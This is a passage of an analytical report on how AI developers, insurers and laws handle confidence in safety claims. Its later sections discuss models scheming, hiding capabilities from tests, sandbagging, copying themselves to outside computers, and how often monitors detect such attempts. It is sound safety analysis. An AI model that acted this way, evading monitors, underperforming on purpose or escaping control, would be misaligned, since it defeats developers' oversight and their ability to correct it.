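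Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran such a test on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models would predict a rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed. The results also depended heavily on the format of the questions. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps by guessing. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them.

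Different models still gave more protection than repeated attempts by the same one. In one of Chen's tests, the errors of six similarly accurate models had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. By the formula for pooled variance, those six models average out errors about as well as two independent models would, while six answers from the best model do little better than one.

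All these experiments give many models the same question, but the refund bill depends on whether one model's failure for one customer makes that model more likely to fail for others. An odd invoice that every model gets wrong still costs only one refund. Mistakes that models share matter more for the catastrophe, where the developer may be relying on a second model to stop a dangerous answer from the first.

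### What insurers will cover

Because insurers pay for their customers' losses, they have to judge whether many will occur at once. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at the same time. Whether a firm's loss is covered can therefore depend on how many other firms suffered the same failure.

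Other insurers have gone further. The Decoder lists AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among those that have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion would apply to any claim that arises from the use of AI, so it would exclude a claim over a single invented discount as well as claims over a thousand linked ones. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked whether theirs had one.

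These broad exclusions are weaker evidence of shared causes than Chubb's narrow one. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links them to fears of correlated losses, but an insurer might also exclude AI because it has too little data to set a price or would rather sell the cover separately. About a decade ago, insurers removed cyberattacks from ordinary policies and then built a market for separate cyber insurance. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicts that AI will follow the same pattern.

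Some insurers already sell separate AI cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's insurance market. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These insurers evidently believe they can price at least part of the risk. But they can limit how much they pay on each policy, so their willingness to sell cover doesn't show that the total harm is small. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the American government to help build a stronger market.

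### Pricing a disaster in advance

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there are none from an AI catastrophe. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (August 2026) proposed copying the way the United States estimates losses from terrorist attacks that haven't happened.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate the losses, such as property damage and disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced an estimate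 of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

In an AI version, the same question would apply to, for example, a model that helps someone release a biological weapon. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, which would make them much harder to estimate than a bomb in one city. They reply that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a pandemic or a large cyberattack, whatever its cause, and that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001.

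Better loss estimates would help a developer decide how confident it needs to be. In the earlier example of a release worth $100 million a year, the developer had to be more than 90% confident in its safety claim because the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If insurers estimated the damage at $240 billion, the required confidence would drop to about 58%. An estimate of $10 trillion would raise it to 99%.

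But the exercise asks insurers to assume that the disaster happens, so it doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is. Carpenter and colleagues also hope the exercise would calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible scenarios, but it is hard to see how it could do that without asking for probabilities. Insurers would also count mainly the losses they insure, which leaves out much of the harm from a catastrophe that kills many people.

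### From near misses to a catastrophe

Near misses, such as the four Anthropic incidents, are too few to provide the missing probability. A developer would need to know how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe. If four near misses have all ended harmlessly, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 53% of near misses would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose it expects four near misses a year and wants the chance of catastrophe to be below one in 10 million a year. Fewer than one near miss in 40 million could then lead to a catastrophe, and the developer would need to observe about 120 million harmless ones to show this with 95% confidence.

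The developer could instead break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. The method of Jones and colleagues could help with the first step, by estimating the chance that a model gives someone dangerous instructions. It can't estimate the chance that the person then makes a weapon and uses it, or that nobody stops them in time. The steps are also not independent, since a skilled attacker is more likely both to get the instructions and to use them successfully.

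New models also make old measurements less useful. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30% between models released in the same year. A later model could just as easily be worse in a situation that nobody has thought to simulate.

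## What frontier safety frameworks and laws require

Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. They set out their rules for these decisions in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since published one. California and New York require large developers by law to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to writing one.

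The current safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, do not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe or a confidence level for the claim that a model is safe. OpenAI presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May 2026 as an explanation of how it meets the legal requirements. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July. In June, xAI (2026) replaced its August 2025 framework, which had set two numerical limits (xAI, 2025).

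| Text | Failure limit | Required confidence | Safety margin | Treatment of one-off harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No number | No number | "Appropriate", no size given | Covers more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Google, April 2026 | No number | No number | Warning level shortly before the dangerous one | More evidence for "severe" than for "significant" harm |
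| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | A "strong argument" | No fixed size since 2024 | Singles out irreversible sabotage |
| xAI, August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; fewer than 1 in 2 answers dishonest on one test | No number | None | Uses a rate per query even for catastrophic misuse |
| xAI, June 2026 | No number | No number | "Appropriate", no size given | Covers severe harm, with no figure |
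| EU code, July 2025 | Developer chooses | No number | Required, no size given | Covers only "systemic" risks |
| California law, 2025 | Developer chooses | No number | Not required | Covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |

Frontier safety frameworks and laws deal with severe harm and leave routine errors, such as wrong refunds, to companies' ordinary policies. They set out a special process for severe harm but don't set a higher confidence level for it.

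### What the law counts as a catastrophe

The California law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI uses nearly the same threshold but counts only deaths.

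New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's law. The ban was the closest either state came to a failure limit, though it didn't define how much risk was unreasonable.

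California's definition covers losses from a "single incident", so a model could contribute to 1,000 unrelated deaths a year, one at a time, without meeting it. The definition is less clear about losses with a shared cause. Suppose one flaw leads a model to attack 100 companies over several months without human oversight, and each company loses $20 million. The losses total $2 billion, but a court could count the attacks as one incident or as 100. American aviation rules would treat the attacks as one failure unless the manufacturer could show that they were independent.

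SB 53 gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". It requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities, so each developer sets its own. British safety regulators use the same figure of 50 deaths as SB 53 for industrial accidents, but attach a yearly probability to it.

The law relies more on disclosure. National Law Review highlights the law's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. These reports help regulators learn from recurring failures and near misses, but they come too late to prevent a catastrophe that happens without warning.

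In its own policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much worse outcomes than California's law does, such as a threat to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It covers California's definition in a separate framework written to comply with that law. "Catastrophic" can therefore refer to 51 deaths or to human extinction, and a confidence level high enough for the first may be far too low for the second.

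### Safety margins without a size

Of the legal texts, only the EU code calls for a safety margin. A signatory must first define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then applies its acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a safety margin", and goes ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The signatory must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may express the result in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers.

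The margin must allow for, among other things, the accuracy of similar past assessments, which could provide a confidence level. If a developer's past risk estimates were too low by more than a factor of ten only one time in 20, a margin of ten would give it about 95% confidence in the next estimate, provided the next model was similar to the earlier ones. AI developers would first have to collect such a record. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for Claude models show how hard that might be, since a margin of ten was sure to be large enough only 72% of the time.

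OpenAI and xAI both promise "appropriate safety margins" in identical sentences, and neither explains how large an appropriate margin is. xAI also promises to review the risk tiers for each category of risk, but its sections on assessing risk define no tiers.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute" between the models it had tested and the point at which models might become dangerous. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It dropped the figure in October 2024.

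Nobody knew how quickly danger grows with effective compute, so a factor of six might have given 99% confidence for one capability and 60% for another. A fixed margin is easy to check, but it gives a known level of confidence only if someone has measured the errors it is supposed to cover.

### Capabilities that nobody can rule out

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It gives this as an example of a safety margin but does not commit to always doing it. Anthropic (2026) took the same precaution when it was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold.

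The practice puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is not dangerous. How cautious it is depends on how much confidence is needed to "rule out" a dangerous capability, and neither company gives a figure. At 95% confidence, a 6% chance that the model has the capability would be enough to trigger extra safeguards, while at 99.9%, a 0.2% chance would be enough.

A low trigger is easy to defend because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion if the model has the capability. They are worth adding whenever the chance that the model has it is above 1%. But safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

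OpenAI introduced that monitoring as its model Astra approached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, an older set of company rules that OpenAI's approach still builds on. By September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

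Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, its safety case depends on the claim that the safeguards are good enough. The practice of assuming the worst about a model's capabilities does not extend to its safeguards. If it did, OpenAI would have to hold back any model whose safeguards might fail, which would probably mean every dangerous model. Instead, it releases a model when it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For Astra, the doubt that matters is about the safeguards, and that doubt is left to judgement.

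### Limits per query

xAI did set numerical limits in 2025. With the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it had built a test of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. The second limit used MASK, a public test that asks a model a question neutrally and then puts it under pressure to lie. The model had to be dishonest less than half the time.

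Neither limit came with a confidence level, which matters a lot on a short test. If a model answers four of 100 restricted questions, it passes, but its true answer rate could easily be above one in 20, or 5%. The developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 9%. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, the developer could allow no more than one answer in 100.

A per-query limit works well for poolable harms such as refunds. If the true error rate is slightly higher than the developer thought, the refund bill is slightly higher too, and it hardly matters which customers receive the wrong answers.

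For weapons, it matters which restricted questions a model answers. A model that answers 4% of them would pass whether those were the least dangerous questions or the ones a weapon-maker most needed. An attacker can also keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one answer, and 60 attempts give 95%. xAI identified five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. On the same assumption, an attacker who needed help with all five and made 60 attempts at each would have a 79% chance of getting it.

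This calculation leaves out a lot. xAI might notice and ban such a user, the model may refuse some questions however often the attacker asks, and a person with instructions still has to make the weapon. A developer would need to estimate all of these before it could turn an answer rate into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose people send 10,000 restricted requests a year and the model answers one in 20, or 500. The risk of catastrophe would then stay below one in 10 million a year only if fewer than one in five billion answers led to a catastrophe.

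The limit on dishonesty, which xAI used for the risk of losing control of a model, has the same weakness. A rate reasonably measures how often a model misleads people about small things, but control could depend on a single lie, such as one about whether the model had tampered with its successor. MASK also puts the model under pressure on purpose, so a rate of nearly one in two does not mean that the model lies that often in ordinary use.

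xAI kept neither number in June 2026. It now relies on evaluations, expert testing and an overall judgement of the evidence. The old limits were weak, but because MASK is public, outsiders could have checked the second one for themselves. They can't check whether xAI has used an appropriate margin.

### Severe harm and recoverable harm

Under Google's framework, a model reaches a "critical capability level" if it could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and a "tracked capability level" if the harm would be significant but not severe. Google assesses the remaining risk in both cases but requires a safety case only at the critical level. Like aviation rules, the framework requires more evidence for worse failures but does not require a stated confidence level. Google does not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe.

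In the framework, Google comes closer to distinguishing poolable from unpoolable risks when it explains how well it should protect its models from theft. It notes that some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to defend against. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage, so it thinks very high security is probably not justified. It reasons similarly about models that manipulate people, because that harm would develop more slowly.

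Google recommends the same security level for all three, so the distinction has little effect on what it requires. It recommends higher levels only for models that greatly speed up or fully automate AI research, because a thief could use them to build much more powerful systems. Higher levels mean stronger protection, but Google doesn't have to be any surer that the protection works.

Google sets alert thresholds just below its critical levels, so that it has time to react if a model improves between assessments. It calls this gap a safety buffer and adjusts it if models are improving faster than expected. The buffer protects less well against a test that underestimates what a model can already do than against progress between tests, because the same error would also delay the alert.

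### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not attach a probability to "acceptable". It removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, note that the old wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make its models safe enough. They also note that a footnote would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

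The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but does not promise to follow its recommendations alone. It does promise to require such an argument, and to delay its models if necessary, when there is clear evidence that it is well ahead of all its competitors in building a model that could automate AI research.

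Two of the recommendations are about confidence. One covers AI systems that might carry out sabotage inside AI companies or governments. The developer should argue that these systems won't "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. If people notice sabotage, they can repair the damage and learn how often it happens, much as the office developer learns from refund requests.

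The other recommendation raises the standard of evidence as models become more capable. A fairly simple argument may be enough when sabotage is only just plausible, but developers should meet "very high evidentiary standards" once AI can automate research. This is the closest any of the frameworks comes to setting a higher confidence level for worse failures. But Anthropic's main reason is that by then AI systems may do much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it. Several pieces of evidence could then be wrong for the same reason, so a developer would need stronger evidence just to be as confident as before.

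Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. Its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

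Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company would break. They still worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

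### Other developers' risks

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to consider its marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

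The weight marginal risk deserves depends on the kind of catastrophe. If each developer's model might independently commit sabotage, the risks add up, as in the earlier example of ten developers. A developer that stops removes its whole share of the total risk, whatever the other nine do.

An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another, so a developer that improves its safeguards may prevent very little harm from misuse by itself. But if ten developers all reason this way, attackers can choose among ten poorly protected models. A limit on marginal risk alone, meaning the risk each release adds to what already exists, could allow every release while total risk stayed far too high.

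Google partly follows this division. When it judges safeguards against misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It does not list these factors for releasing models that raise the risks of automated AI research or misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Anthropic also argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. That may be true, but the claim needs as much scrutiny as the claim that release is safe, especially when the developer would profit from the release.

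### The case for a numerical limit

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies generally failed to define quantitative risk tolerances, which set limits on failure, so there was no definite claim to which a confidence level could apply.

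The scores are low partly because the researchers think companies should use numbers. The scores also measure what companies write, not what they do. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not added a numerical limit on catastrophe, and xAI has removed the two it had.

Researchers had asked for limits on risk itself from early on. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy institute IAPS, criticised one of Anthropic's early thresholds, under which a model counted as dangerously autonomous if it passed at least half of a set of tasks at least one time in ten. It is hard to tell from such a threshold how much danger society is in. IAPS preferred limits on risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI.

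Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities. But because risk estimates are so unreliable, they recommended that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use a chosen level of acceptable risk to help set those thresholds. They also thought that regulators ultimately had more legitimacy than companies to choose that level.

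Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with mass casualties. Experts estimate that ten people a year seriously attempt one, and that each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI. A model that doubled each person's chance would add one in 100,000 a year. The developer can therefore set its capability threshold at a doubling, and test whether people do twice as well with the model as without it.

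The estimate of ten people may be wrong. If 100 people a year make an attempt, a model that doubles their chances of success adds one in 10,000 to the annual risk, which is ten times the limit. Suppose the experts are only 50% confident that the number is ten or fewer, but 95% confident that it is 100 or fewer. A developer that must be 95% confident of staying within the limit would have to set its threshold at a 10% increase in people's chances rather than a doubling. The required confidence therefore determines the safety margin, which is a factor of ten in this example.

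The stricter threshold is also much harder to test. If 20% of people complete a laboratory task without the model, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling to 40%. Detecting an increase to 22% takes about 6,500 in each group. Developers are unlikely to run a trial that large for every new model, so they would have to assume that the model was over the threshold or find another kind of evidence.

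### Why developers rely on judgement

Developers give reasonable arguments against fixed numbers. Google says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. Anthropic has found that its most accurate tests change often and that fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid. In 2025, xAI contrasted AI with aerospace because nobody can foresee everything the public will do with a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also expresses doubt that AI safety cases can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

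These are good reasons to distrust a precise probability of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to leave out a confidence level. Confidence in a safety case is a judgement anyway, and a developer with poor evidence can say that its confidence is low. A developer that releases a model has already decided that its doubt is small enough, even if it hasn't written down how much doubt it has. Stating a confidence level would let others dispute it and, for claims that experience can test, check later whether the developer was overconfident.

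Publishing a confidence level could also do harm. Readers may mistake "99% confident" for a measurement when it is only an opinion, and a company that wants to release a model can choose a figure that supports release. A separate estimate from an outside reviewer could reduce the second problem.

Developers that don't want to publish a probability for each model could at least define the words they use for likelihood, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Google may accept the risk of misalignment at its lower, tracked level if it judges a model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed for a material risk of significant harm, but it doesn't define the phrase. Suppose ten models pass this test, and each model's chance of having those tendencies is independent of the others. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the most that the climate panel's scale allows, there is a 65% chance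 that at least one of the ten has them. If it means 0.1%, the chance is about 1%.

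## How AI safety cases have handled confidence in practice

Developers have published a few safety cases and risk reports for real models, and outside researchers have reviewed some of them. This work mostly covers severe harm rather than routine errors such as wrong refunds, and it gives some idea of how confident a careful assessor can be about the worst outcomes.

### Seven claims that must all be true

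Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in one small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case was an inability argument, which relies on what a model cannot do rather than on safeguards. To conclude that releasing the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, the developer had to show that the model would neither make conventional attacks easier nor enable new kinds of attack.

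The piece had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them. If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% for every component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

The other method, called "sum of doubts", adds up the doubt about each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% confidence. This method works even if the claims aren't independent, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

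| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts | If all seven are true or false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The two methods give nearly the same result when confidence is high, so assuming independence does little harm here. If the same mistake could make several necessary claims false, the conclusion is more likely to hold than the independence assumption implies, because the failures overlap. For backup safeguards, the assumption overstates safety, because a shared mistake can remove protection that the developer was counting on.

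Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and they looked at only a small piece of one case. With 50 necessary components, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If a possible catastrophe called for 99.9% overall, even the seven-component piece would need 99.986% for each, or a doubt of one in 7,000. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

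They suggest that the task might be easier with diverse arguments for the same claim, or with a claim that allows a stated amount of risk rather than none.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the figures for the components with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. They used language models as the experts, which lets an outsider repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning but doesn't make the estimates accurate. Even accurate models often choose the same wrong answer, so five models that agree may be little more reliable than one.

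Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but they thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. One use of the numbers is to decide which doubts to investigate first. Suppose one doubt has a 10% chance of being justified and would cut confidence by 20 percentage points if it were, while another has a 50% chance and would cut confidence by five points. The expected losses are 2 and 2.5 points. If the first doubt takes a month to settle and the second takes a week, the developer should start with the second.

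Standards in other industries often specify how much of this work is enough. Carmakers have one for electronics and aircraft manufacturers have one for software, but frontier AI developers have none, so they must decide for themselves when to stop.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

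*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the case. They praised DeepMind for a clear and unusually explicit argument but found no analysis of whether its rigour matched the severity of the harm. They did that analysis themselves, using a scheme from the car industry that combines the severity of a failure, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it. DeepMind was concerned with severe harm, exposure could be high if staff used the model on products such as Search and Android, and the model might get around human oversight. The reviewers concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour.

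DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers settled on more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a definition, nobody can attach a confidence level to the claim. A reader might be 99% sure that Gemini could not kill a million people but only 80% sure that it could not cause a billion dollars in losses.

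The most damaging criticism was of the theory that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. Both were accidents rather than sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's update shows that a single change accepted under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm.

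Good test results can't raise confidence in a safety argument above confidence in the theory behind it. Suppose the reviewers were 99% confident that Gemini lacked at least one of the two abilities, but only 80% confident in the theory that severe harm required both. The argument would then support about 79% confidence that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, and perfect tests would raise that only to 80%.

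The claim that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities may also be less certain than it looks. If the chance that it has each ability is 10%, and the two are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But the same progress in training could produce both abilities at once, in which case the chance that it has both is closer to 10%.

Two of the reviewers also used Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to weigh how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They found that it made them think harder about the evidence, but that its results were not directly useful. Tests of stealth pose a particular problem because a stealthy model might fail them on purpose.

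An inability argument also goes out of date. The reviewers noted that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to create some of the abilities that its safety case depends on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what model behaviour would invalidate it.

These doubts also affect companies that build on frontier models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a firm that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The firm's own safety case would have to include one for the AI, which frontier developers do not currently supply. They also found that moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

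The paper's main concern was that executives may approve safety cases they don't understand, particularly when AI has written them. It proposed that whoever makes the decision should have to explain the case, predict what follows from it and challenge it. The researchers designed tests for this but had not yet tried them on anyone. An executive who hears "95% confident" but can't tell what would lower the figure is poorly placed to judge whether 95% is enough.

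### Multiplying risks described in words

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the models the company had by 15 July, including one it used only internally. Much of the report is about misalignment. For example, a model with wide access inside an organisation might alter the results of safety research and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic divides this risk by the kind of misalignment that could cause it, and treats each part as a product:

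expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards limit catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, present in many situations | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
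| Unknown, present only in some situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Small differences in how people read the words compound when the factors are multiplied. For the misalignment in the second row, one reader might assume a 1% chance that it exists, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, which gives one in 2,500. Another might assume 5%, 30% and 60%, which gives about one in 110. Both could describe their factors with the same words, but their results differ by a factor of 22.

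The factors also depend on each other. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to notice it, so its safeguards are probably worse than it thinks. If safeguards stop 90% of the harm in general but only 20% in that situation, then 80% gets through rather than 10%, and the risk is eight times higher.

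Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. The evidence is that they do badly in tests that require them to reason secretly or disguise their actions. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests and hide its abilities. Anthropic accepts that this claim could be wrong and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

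As with the worst-case bound, doubt about this one claim could make up most of the overall risk, no matter how good the evidence is for the other claims. To lower that risk substantially, Anthropic would have to become more confident about covert capabilities or find protection that works even if the claim is false.

Anthropic also claims that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but doesn't justify that claim. Anthropic has prepared for exactly these eight routes, so its success against them is poor evidence about a route it hasn't thought of. The product of the factors doesn't reflect this doubt, since it covers only the routes on the list.

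### Harm that people can undo and harm that they cannot

For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to act many times, and that many of those actions would happen where the company monitors its models. It argues that the monitoring would catch at least one of them, and that the company would then stop the model and repair the damage.

The argument is strong even if the monitoring is only moderately good. If monitoring detects one attempt in five, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 99% chance of detecting at least one in 20. Missing most attempts doesn't matter much, because people can still undo what the model did before they caught it.

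When the harm is irreversible, monitoring must catch the model before its first success. Suppose the monitoring detects one attempt in five, and the model keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model succeeds before it is caught about 5% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it succeeds about 83% of the time. Monitoring that relies on repeated attempts to catch the model therefore protects well against irreversible harm only if most attempts fail.

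Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from irreversible threats created by its internal use of models. It concentrates on a model copying itself to outside computers or running inside the company for a long time without permission. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself, or that the harm would be limited once it had. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic had already found its evidence more reassuring about harms that require a model to avoid detection for a long time than about harms from a single action.

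Even for reversible harm, the calculation assumes that the monitoring has an independent chance of detecting each attempt. The monitor that would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. At that rate, the chance of detecting at least one of 20 attempts is about 18%, and probably lower, since whatever caused the monitor to miss one attempt could make it miss the others too. Mowshowitz also objects that nobody noticed Anthropic's hacking incidents until the company went back to look for them.

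Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse work than it could. If a model put slightly less effort into thousands of pieces of safety research, it would do little damage each time, but the losses would add up rather than average out because they would have the same cause and push in the same direction. Mowshowitz expects people to catch deliberate sandbagging eventually, but thinks a model that lacks motivation would be harder to spot.

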